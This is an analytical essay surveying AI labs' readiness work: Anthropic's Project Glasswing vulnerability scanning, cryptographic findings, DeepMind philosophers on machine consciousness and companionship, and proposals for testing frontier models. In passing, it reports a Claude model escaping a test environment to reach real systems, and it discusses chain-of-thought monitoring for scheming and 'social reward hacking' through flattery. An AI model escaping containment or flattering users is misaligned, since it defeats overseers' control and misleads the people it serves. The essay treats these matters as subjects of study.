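One objection to the Institute is that its staff study the company that pays them. Their head, Clark, also owns a good deal of that company. Huxiu reports that Forbes put his fortune at $15.5 billion in September. A finding that led governments to restrict AI could cost him a lot of money. He has called for stricter regulation anyway, which counts in his favour, though a general call for rules puts less of his money at risk than a specific finding about Claude would.

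Anthropic's economists have been free to differ publicly from their chief executive. Dario Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. A year later he had softened his tone, presenting automation as a way to multiply workers' output (Fortune, 2026). In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Korinek and his colleagues modelled the American economy in 2030. In their model, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only in scenarios where growth is faster than any in history.

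The economists' disagreement with Amodei is limited evidence of independence, because their views were mostly more reassuring than his, and customers and investors have little reason to object to that. The retraining review is somewhat better evidence, because it undermines the most comfortable answer for displaced workers, and Anthropic itself proposes training grants. A finding that Claude specifically had done harm would be stronger evidence still.

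Publishing data helps because outsiders can use it to reach conclusions that Anthropic didn't. Edlich and Slok used the Index to argue that AI was holding down the wages of the lowest paid, a conclusion unflattering to Claude. But they had to accept Anthropic's classifications, because the transcripts are private. Societal Impacts has also released a dataset for independent researchers.

Anthropic could go further without making anyone's conversations public. Some national statistical agencies let approved researchers analyse confidential tax records in secure facilities, and check the results only to make sure they don't identify anyone. Anthropic could let outside economists rerun the Index on the same terms, and give up any right to stop them from publishing.

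## Project Glasswing and preparing software defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that it said was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company let organisations that maintain important software use the model, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar one. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public.

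### What the tests showed

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Developers had fixed both before Anthropic described them.

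Anthropic attributes these skills to the model's general ability in coding and reasoning, so any lab that builds a good enough coding model should expect it to be good at hacking too.

Anthropic held the model back because it had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first. The announcement did not cite a threshold set in advance, comparable to OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity.

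Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview protected people only from that model. The company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without protections. The decision therefore gave defenders some time to prepare, and Project Glasswing was meant to help them do so.

### Who got access

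Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google and Apple, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also let more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic asked its partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised to publish its own findings within 90 days.

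Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model, and participants would pay once the credits ran out. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic was already discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access.

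Measuring the model's abilities and deciding not to release it were safety evaluation, while choosing which defenders to help, getting software repaired and talking to governments were readiness work. The scans were both, because each flaw they found was evidence of what the model could do and something for a developer to fix. This made it unusually easy to move from testing to preparation. By contrast, a test showing that a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't identify specific things to repair.

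The tests also carry risks. Anthropic's *Security*, an index of security announcements, lists a July report on three cases in which a Claude model got out of a test environment and accessed real systems, much as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

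Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious ones. They found about 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It expected more patches soon because many of the reports were recent, but admitted that it was adding to the load on "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

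Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has since followed the repairs, relying partly on a public ledger in which Anthropic records its open-source findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. In about two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

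The repair rate implied by those figures, about half a per cent, is misleading because most maintainers had not yet heard about the flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated in September that Anthropic had passed on only about a tenth of its findings, because people had to check them first. Maintainers had fixed fewer than one in ten of the flaws they knew about, which is still a poor result.

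The ledger also misses many repairs. In September it listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, more than the ledger's total, in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. There is no public count of the partners' fixes to their own code, so nobody outside the project can say how many of the 10,000 serious flaws remain.

Maintainers also tend to rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Maintainers have some reason to play down problems in their own software, but the outside reviewers in May also lowered the severity ratings of many of the flaws.

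In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects an opt-in scanner that sends them unreviewed bug reports (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers learn about flaws sooner, but they have to check the reports themselves. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received because the problems were not security flaws. They confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

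Companies have repaired their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that uses Anthropic's public models, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They had paid staff and could change the code without asking anyone else. This suggests that Anthropic should have reversed its $100 million and $4 million commitments, or at least made them less unequal. Credits mostly help people find flaws (though the model can also draft patches), while open-source projects are short of people with time to review and install the repairs. Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support towards repair, but the ledger shows little sign of this so far.

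### Who gets protected first

Project Glasswing let Anthropic, a private company, decide who could defend themselves first. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, so Anthropic was helping businesses it profits from. Anyone choosing partners would probably have included these three, because so much of the world runs on their software. But a bank that competes with JPMorganChase might reasonably ask why its rival got the model first.

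As long as the model is too dangerous to give to everyone, somebody has to decide who gets access. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to do this work. That would be an improvement because the body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from organisations that were turned down. In October, security teams were still applying to Anthropic for access.

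Small organisations have a stronger complaint. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. A county hospital would not qualify on that basis, although an attack could kill its patients. Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

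The best defence of Project Glasswing is that small organisations mostly use software written by others. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a hospital benefits without scanning any code, and it probably has no one who could use Mythos Preview anyway. But the hospital is protected from that flaw only after it installs the repair, which may mean taking a machine out of use and checking that a scanner or drug pump still works with the new version. Project Glasswing did little to help with that. Anthropic advised organisations to install patches faster, require more than a password to log in and keep good records of network activity. The advice is sensible, but the hospital still needs someone to carry it out.

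### Whether the project was an advertisement

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing the details. Garrity also suspected marketing, although he accepted that AI is good at finding flaws.

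Some evidence of the model's abilities comes from outside Anthropic. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it to be the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with the new model as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. These results make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the danger. They don't quite refute Schneier, because the institute tested the model's ability to carry out attacks, and Mozilla compared two Anthropic models, so a rival's model might have found many of the same flaws.

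Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The industry usually waits 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch is available. In April, Anthropic published digital fingerprints of its descriptions of many flaws so it could later prove what it had found. But by November it had made public less than a fifth of its open-source findings. Slow repairs therefore make Anthropic's claims harder to check, as well as leaving users exposed.

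The announcement was surely good publicity for Anthropic, which sells security products to the people the announcement alarmed. But Anthropic also gave up the revenue from a general release of its best model. The announcement was still useful as a warning, because it got large companies to look for flaws in their own code.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre offers the best evidence on whether this preparation was enough. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. It also says that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand in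 a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools against the European Commission in October. The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Typical weaknesses were forgotten keys or unprotected connections that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

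Project Glasswing mostly prepared for a different problem, because its partners were looking for unknown flaws in major software while attackers were getting in through known weaknesses that organisations had neglected. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public did not help either, because the attackers succeeded with weaker models. The preparation was clearly not enough for the organisations that were attacked, many of which probably needed a competent administrator more than a frontier model.

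It is harder to say whether the project prevented other attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that developers repaired the flaws in time. The figure excludes the thousands of findings that are still secret. The NCSC remained concerned, and on 1 December it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

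### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A second set of test results led to preparation outside the labs at the end of the year. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government and agreed with it on what to disclose and when. Three days earlier, American agencies had announced that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The National Security Agency urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

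These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the cryptography itself rather than patch a faulty line of code. The American post-quantum standards already provide a replacement, and the weaknesses do not affect them because they rest on different mathematics. The labs could therefore tell everyone what to do without explaining what was wrong, and did not have to choose fifty organisations to protect first. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and promised to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

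Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports this sort of caution. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that labs should coordinate with governments and cryptographers before disclosing anything that threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because cryptography is strong as a result of decades of open attempts to break it, and no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. She has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

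Anthropic's other recent work fits her distinction. On 30 November it published a new attack on certain mathematical structures behind post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser says this attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use, so publishing it gave cryptographers something to study at little risk. Withholding the more serious findings prevents independent cryptographers from checking how bad they are or whether the labs have missed a related problem. The joint statement also mentions no government except that of the United States, although people everywhere rely on the same cryptography.

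## Philosophers at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind employs philosophers to prepare for problems that nobody can find by scanning code or testing a model. For example, they ask whether people could owe anything to an AI system and how attached people should become to one. These questions will be harder to deal with once companies have built products around one answer and millions of users have got used to it.

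### From one philosopher to several

Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, joined DeepMind in 2017. According to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which summarises a profile in the Guardian, he was for a time the only philosopher at a frontier AI lab. Most people who worried about AI then either feared that a future superintelligence would go rogue or dealt with present harms such as biased facial recognition. Gabriel tried to bridge these two groups in a 2020 paper. He argued that getting a machine to follow a set of values is hard, but choosing the values is harder when people disagree so deeply.

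In 2024 Gabriel and his colleagues published a 267-page report on the ethics of AI assistants. The report treated alignment as a relationship between the AI, its user, its developer and society, so an assistant could do everything its user wanted and still be misaligned. For example, an assistant that learns to please its user may flatter them, which Gabriel calls "social reward hacking". *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025), by Gabriel and colleagues, discussed software that acts with little human intervention, such as an agent that compares prices and completes a purchase.

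In spring 2025 Google DeepMind advertised for a "post-AGI" research scientist. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* lists the job's subjects as economics, law, health and wellbeing, education, machine consciousness, and the path from AGI to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human in every domain. The scientist would also build "evaluation frameworks" for measuring AI's effects on society. This is easier for a subject like economics, where data on wages is already collected, than for machine consciousness, which there is no agreed way to detect.

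Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher of cognitive science, joined Google DeepMind in May 2026 with the job title "Philosopher". Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* lists his subjects as machine consciousness, human-AI relationships and AGI readiness. In his CV, Shevlin (2026) calls the last "AGI & human flourishing", which suggests he will think more about how people could live well alongside AGI than about emergency plans. Gabriel had joined nine years earlier, although Faisal (2026), in *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious*, calls Shevlin the company's first in-house philosopher.

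Google DeepMind also hired the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in 2026 to work on AGI and society. She had already written with Gabriel about aligning language models with human values. She has argued that AI could cause a catastrophe gradually, through many smaller harms that weaken institutions until they can't withstand a shock. A test of one model for one dangerous ability would probably miss that kind of catastrophe.

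### Whether an AI system could have interests that matter

If an AI system could suffer, a lab might wrong it by retraining it, deleting it or subjecting it to hostile tests, and a company that ran millions of copies could wrong millions of them. Making the system enjoy its work might also be wrong. Shevlin has written an essay on whether it is acceptable to design AI that genuinely loves serving people, and Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that creating willing servants with moral status would violate their autonomy.

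Mistakenly deciding that AI systems have such interests would also be harmful. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns that people could divert concern and resources from humans and animals, and unjustifiably limit how labs monitor and test their models. Those limits would directly affect safety evaluation, since much of it consists of provoking models to misbehave.

Shevlin thinks behaviour and relationships might give an AI system a claim to moral consideration even if nobody ever finds out whether it is conscious. In *Behaviourism's Revenge*, Shevlin (2025) imagines that humans befriend an alien species with its own science, art and friendships, then discover that the aliens have no conscious experience according to the best theories. He argues that they might still deserve significant moral consideration because they make plans, act autonomously and form relationships.

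He offers two main reasons for taking this view seriously. One is that the science of consciousness is poorly placed to settle the matter. Theories multiply without anyone refuting them, and more than 150 people signed a letter dismissing one of the leading theories as pseudoscience. The other is that morality covers more than pleasure and pain. People also care about keeping promises, fairness and respect for others' autonomy. Shevlin would therefore give public attitudes "a seat at the table" in deciding whether an AI system is conscious, but not "a casting vote". He wrote in *Contra Chiang on Machine Consciousness* that current models are unlikely to be conscious.

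Shevlin himself raises the most serious objection to the view that consciousness is wholly a matter of interpretation, which is that suffering doesn't seem to depend on how people interpret it. A lobster in boiling water either feels pain or doesn't, however people feel about lobsters. He thinks this objection is powerful and defends a more moderate version of the view. But even the moderate version has a problem with chatbots, because companies design them to be likeable. A company could strengthen its product's claim to moral consideration by making it more charming, while an animal that suffers without charm would get none. The philosopher de Ruiter also considers social relationships insufficient grounds for moral status, according to *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026).

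Others think AI probably can't be conscious. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, and that even building AI that seems conscious is a bad idea. Shevlin has a reply forthcoming. Alexander Lerchner, a senior scientist at Google DeepMind, argues that AI can simulate consciousness but can't have it.

Shevlin is more convincing when he predicts what the public will believe. In his 2024 paper *Consciousness, Machines, and Moral Status*, he expected changing public attitudes to settle the debate, if anything did, as people formed closer relationships with AI. That could happen even if Seth is right, so governments may have to decide how to treat AI systems while scientists still disagree.

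### Anthropic's work on model welfare

Anthropic studies the same question, which it calls model welfare, and Campbell's policy work at OpenAI had included digital sentience. Anthropic has run experiments and taken some simple precautions. In 2025, for example, it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. This barely affects ordinary users, so it is reasonable even if the chance that Claude can suffer is very small.

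The experiments are harder to interpret. AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* describes one in which researchers inserted the representation of a concept into Claude's processing. Claude sometimes reported an intrusive thought before it had written anything about the concept, which suggests it has some access to its own internal states. But Anthropic's best model at the time did this in only about a fifth of trials, and a system could monitor itself without feeling anything.

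Asking a model whether it is conscious is much less informative. AI Frontiers also reports that earlier models endorsed the statement "I have phenomenal consciousness" with 90 to 95 per cent consistency, even before developers had trained them on human feedback. The models had learned from text by people, nearly all of whom think they themselves are conscious, so they might have said this whether or not it was true.

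### What kinds of attachment to encourage

The answer to this question would affect small details of a product. A companion app can greet its user by a nickname, bring up last week's worries, and become more affectionate over the months. Each feature may comfort a lonely user, but it also gives them a reason to keep paying.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) argues that people's growing tendency to see minds in chatbots results largely from "deliberate design decisions". He calls such systems "anthropomimetic", meaning designed to imitate people. Users may therefore trust or invest in a companion because they wrongly believe it has feelings, and neglect other people. *Behaviourism’s Revenge* notes that court filings link intimate chatbot relationships to several suicides, and calls for tighter regulation and development standards.

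Shevlin also cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries. Roughly a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Adaptive behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, seemed to influence this belief more than statements of sympathy did. A company that removed phrases like "I'm so sorry to hear that" might therefore do little to change what users believe.

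*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), which Shevlin lists among his papers, argues that the right norms for an AI system depend on its role, as they do for people. A good tutor wants her pupil to need her less over time. The maker of an AI tutor can share that aim if schools pay it for results, but a company that sells AI companionship by monthly subscription loses a customer when the user no longer needs the companion.

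The main objection to discouraging attachment is that adults can decide for themselves what comforts them. Taking a companion away can also hurt people. When the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, users described their companions as "lobotomized" and mourned them like partners. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin suggests that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", to which people can attribute beliefs and desires in a limited sense. If he is right, a model that denied having any mental states to discourage attachment would also mislead its users.

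These objections are reasons not to ban AI companions, but they don't justify every method of keeping a customer. A company could let people choose an affectionate companion without designing it to become more affectionate when they try to cancel.

### Gemini's manner

Google trains its Gemini models not to pretend to be people, so they shouldn't claim to have had a childhood or to have missed a user. This is partly thanks to Gabriel's work, according to The Next Web's summary of the Guardian's reporting.

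The evidence for that link is weak. It is one sentence in a second-hand summary that leaves out who made the decision, when they made it, and what they would have done without Gabriel. The link is plausible, because he co-wrote a 2024 paper on this subject with Akbulut, Weidinger and others. *All Too Human?* warned that users could form emotional connections to human-like AI and come to rely on it too much, harming their privacy and autonomy.

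But Google had other reasons to make its models less human-like. In 2022 its engineer Blake Lemoine announced that LaMDA, an earlier Google model, was conscious, and tried to find it a lawyer. After that, the company's publicity staff, like its philosophers, could have concluded that the models should seem less human. An internal document showing that Gabriel's team had changed the training instructions would be much better evidence of the philosophers' influence.

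The policy may also have side effects. *Google’s Paradigms of Intelligence team says safety features make Gemini less ‘spiritual’* (Greene, 2026) describes four experiments by another Google team. The team found that training models not to attribute consciousness to themselves could also make them reluctant to attribute minds to other things, in cases where most people would. Such a model might give odd answers about whether a dog can be sad. The headline names Gemini, but the researchers tested three small open models, two from Google's Gemma family and one from Meta, so Gemini may not have the same problem. Google could check by asking Gemini about animals before and after the relevant training.

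### Whose values a system should follow

Suppose a father asks an assistant how to hit his six-year-old son as punishment. They live in a country where this is legal and most adults approve of it, but the company that built the assistant publicly opposes it. Gabriel's account of alignment identifies the parties who disagree, but not whose view should prevail.

Bales and Gabriel (2026), in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, recommend public deliberation for disputes of this kind, though their subject is how society should treat AI systems when people disagree about whether those systems are conscious. They hope people can find an "overlapping consensus", supporting the same policy for different reasons. Two people might both want to ban games in which players torment a lifelike AI character, one because the character could be suffering and the other because the games make players cruel.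 Where there is no consensus, Bales and Gabriel look for compromises that give every side something. Without public deliberation, they argue, people may end up in open conflict or give up. In the father's case, the assistant could compromise by refusing to explain how to hit the child but helping with other kinds of discipline, without lecturing him.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) uses the example of corporal punishment to argue that AI should not represent every widely held value. It cites UNICEF estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An assistant that reflected local opinion would therefore endorse something that AI labs say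 they reject.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh can reply that their earlier work already set limits on pluralism, based on human rights or on principles of deliberation. A limit based on human rights would probably protect the child. But the limits would then decide the hardest cases, and a company in London or California would be overruling the majority in some countries. Deliberation doesn't avoid this problem, since a six-year-old can't take part. Bales and Gabriel admit that deliberation is also slow and hard to sustain, while a lab has to choose a default before each release.

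Part of the difficulty may come from expecting one assistant to suit everybody. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, criticises treating alignment with human values as a single dimension. It also questions the usual technical response of making a single AI system better at representing diverse views. Different communities could have different assistants. This would work well for etiquette or religious holidays, but it would not help the six-year-old, whose community approves of hitting him.

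### What researchers can measure

An evaluator who asks a model to break into a network can see whether it succeeded. No comparable observation would show that a model is suffering, because the main theories of consciousness differ on what to look for. The same attachment to a model might help one user and isolate another. Testing whether a model has the right values requires someone to decide which answers are right, based on their own values.

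Researchers can still measure parts of these problems. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes checking whether a system has states that would be good or bad experiences if it were conscious. If a lab found that a training method produced something like distress, it could avoid that method without first solving the problem of consciousness. Researchers would still need a theory of what makes a state good or bad for a machine. The Bayesian framework in *From cacophony to hierarchy* combines people's commitments to different theories with the evidence about a system. People who start from different theories may still disagree, but they can identify the assumption behind their disagreement.

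*AI and Consciousness* (2026), by a DeepMind researcher, recommends studying whether people perceive AI as conscious. This is much easier than studying whether AI is conscious, since researchers can run surveys and vary one feature of a chatbot at a time. The results would not show whether the chatbot feels anything, as the paper acknowledges, but they would help with decisions about users' attachment to chatbots. A lab could decide in advance to redesign a product if more than a set share of its users believed that it loved them.

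To test how a model handles conflicts of value, *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes measuring how it responds when a user pushes back. A good model would keep the disagreement visible and change its position only for a reason. The paper warns that testing the model alone isn't enough, because a chat interface that collects approval from users can still reward agreement. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) adds that a model's answers may not reveal the values behind them. In one domain, models had similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how faithfully they followed an organisation's decision process. Evaluators would therefore have to examine how a model reached its decision as well as what it decided.

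### Respectability and influence

In its report on the post-AGI advertisement, 404 Media called AGI a useful marketing strategy, echoing Hanna and Bender's complaint about commercial interests. Philosophers could make the marketing more effective, because a company that employs them looks thoughtful whether or not it takes their advice. In March 2025, for example, Google Workspace, the company's office software business, interviewed Gabriel for its newsletter. The interview, *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025), opens with a list of Google's new AI agents.

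The commercial pressure is strong. Demis Hassabis has described the AI race as "wartime", and Varsity reports that 60 British MPs signed a letter in 2025 expressing concern that DeepMind had broken international safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gabriel had been there for eight years by then. Helen King, who sets DeepMind's strategy on responsible AI, compares the work to making a knife, since the maker can't control how people use it but can cover the blade and warn them. The comparison understates Google's responsibility, because the maker of a chatbot also decides how friendly it will be.

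The case for employing philosophers inside the company is that they can object while engineers are still designing a product. An outside critic usually sees it after release, when changes are expensive and users may already be attached to it. If Gabriel and Shevlin resigned, Google would still build assistants, probably with less careful thought. Shevlin has kept a part-time post at Cambridge, so he would still have a job if he fell out with the company. But his connection with Google predates his job there, as the company gave him $50,000 in 2022 for work on language models and empathy.

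Lerchner's paper offers some evidence about how freely they can publish. His conclusion is convenient for Google, since a company has no duties to software that can't feel anything. Even so, The Verge's *From ChatGPT to Gemini* reports that after 404 Media asked for comment, the DeepMind letterhead disappeared from the paper and a disclaimer about the author's "personal views" moved to the top. Google DeepMind evidently doesn't require its staff to share one position, since it employs both Lerchner and Shevlin, who disagree in public about machine consciousness. It seems more concerned that readers will mistake either man's position for its own.

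## The DeepMind Institute and its review of economic policies

The DeepMind Institute, launched on 16 September 2026, publishes essays about AGI with a standing notice that they are not Google's official view. Its three directors, according to Constantin, are Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika. Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, is also the managing editor. Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society.

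Curi reports that the directors want to make complex academic research accessible to the public and to show a range of views. In their introductory essay, they argue that society needs broad debate to reach a consensus on AGI. They expect their authors to disagree with each other and to change their minds as evidence comes in. Their own worries are cyberattacks and biological risks now, and later a loss of control over systems that improve themselves.

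The DeepMind Institute is closer to a magazine than to a research department like the Anthropic Institute, despite the similar names. Many of its authors have research jobs at Google. Each of its three directors has written or co-written an essay for it besides the introduction.

### What the notice permits and what it costs

Notices like this are common. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote for the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) stated that his views were his own and not necessarily those of Anthropic, whose Institute he had joined.

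The notice lets authors reach conclusions that Google has not agreed to. An economist can recommend a tax Google would have to pay, or a safety researcher can criticise a training method Google uses, without the company having to adopt or reject the idea. If Google had to approve every essay as company policy, its lawyers and lobbyists would probably remove most of what makes the essays worth reading.

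A drawback of the review is that none of its essays commits Google to anything. If an author recommends taxing capital to support people who have lost their jobs, Google can lobby against that tax without contradicting itself. Anthropic has taken more of a risk by presenting some economic policies as its own. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company writes that "our priority is expanded unemployment insurance" in a scenario with 10 per cent unemployment. That statement doesn't bind Anthropic either, but journalists can compare it with what the company's lobbyists ask for.

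The notice is also easier to believe for some authors than for others. Readers would be unlikely to mistake a visiting academic's essay for company policy. But Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival labs on his proposal for testing AI models before he published it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The essay came out on X two months before the Institute opened. Hassabis was Google DeepMind's chief executive at the time, so officials he briefed could reasonably have assumed that the company supported the plan.

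Google could keep the notice and also reply to some of the essays. When an essay recommends something Google has the power to do, the company could publish a short explanation of whether it will.

### From readable reasoning to utopia

By the end of October the site had ten essays besides the introduction, covering both technical safety and social questions. In one of the DeepMind Institute's opening essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan discuss "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. They want it to stay readable so that people can monitor it for signs of scheming or deception. Their concern is timely because Astra's written reasoning was less revealing than its predecessor's in OpenAI's tests.

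In another opening essay, *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough, and that people must decide which transformations they want from AGI. Cave is an outside author who directs a centre for the study of AI at Cambridge. He draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century to propose a pragmatic utopianism "of humility and hope". The humility seems wise, because utopian governments killed many people in that century.

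Later essays cover the value of work, AI in science, the case for spreading AI's benefits globally, and cheating and whistleblowing in swarms of AI agents. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. They compare this to earlier transitions in the history of life, such as the appearance of multicellular organisms, which they describe as highly social. If they are right, an evaluator who tests one copy of a model could badly underestimate what a thousand copies can do. Somebody would also have to decide who is responsible for a group of agents that belong to different owners.

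*The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) applies a similar idea to the economy. AI agents have improved exponentially, but Alex Imas, who directs Google DeepMind's work on AGI economics, writes that the wider economy seems "almost remarkably unchanged". He thinks part of the explanation is that economists have been studying single agents when they should be studying how organisations use them.

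He and his co-authors therefore separate competence, or skill at tasks like coding and mathematics, from coordination, or the ability of agents to work together. The economist Ronald Coase's theory of why companies exist helps explain why coordination matters. Coase argued that it is often cheaper to tell an employee what to do than to negotiate a contract for every task. But a company gets harder to manage as it grows, and eventually it is cheaper to buy additional work from someone else, which limits the company's size. Highly competent agents would make a company's staff more productive without necessarily making the company easier to run. Agents that coordinated well enough could remove that limit, and a few enormous companies might then do what thousands do today.

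Imas concludes that researchers should track coordination more closely, since most benchmarks don't yet measure it, and should expect AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. The evidence that wages change first is mixed. Edlich and Slok found an effect on wages but not on employment, whereas the Stanford study found lower employment among young workers. If wages do fall first, a government that waits for unemployment to rise before helping people will start late.

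### Hassabis's proposal for testing frontier models

Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July, soon after a confusing month for the industry. Axios reports that the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

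In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an American standards body for AI to replace the current improvised approach. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that regulates Wall Street firms under a federal agency's supervision. The new body would develop tests and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests that concern national security. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on its board.

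The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", whether it was open or closed and whatever country it came from. Under the proposal, the labs that build such models would:

- share each model for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first
- have to pass the assessment before deploying a model in the United States, once the tests have proved effective
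- work with the body to fix critical weaknesses that people discover after release
- probably pay most of the body's costs
- slow down development together, if the danger becomes serious enough

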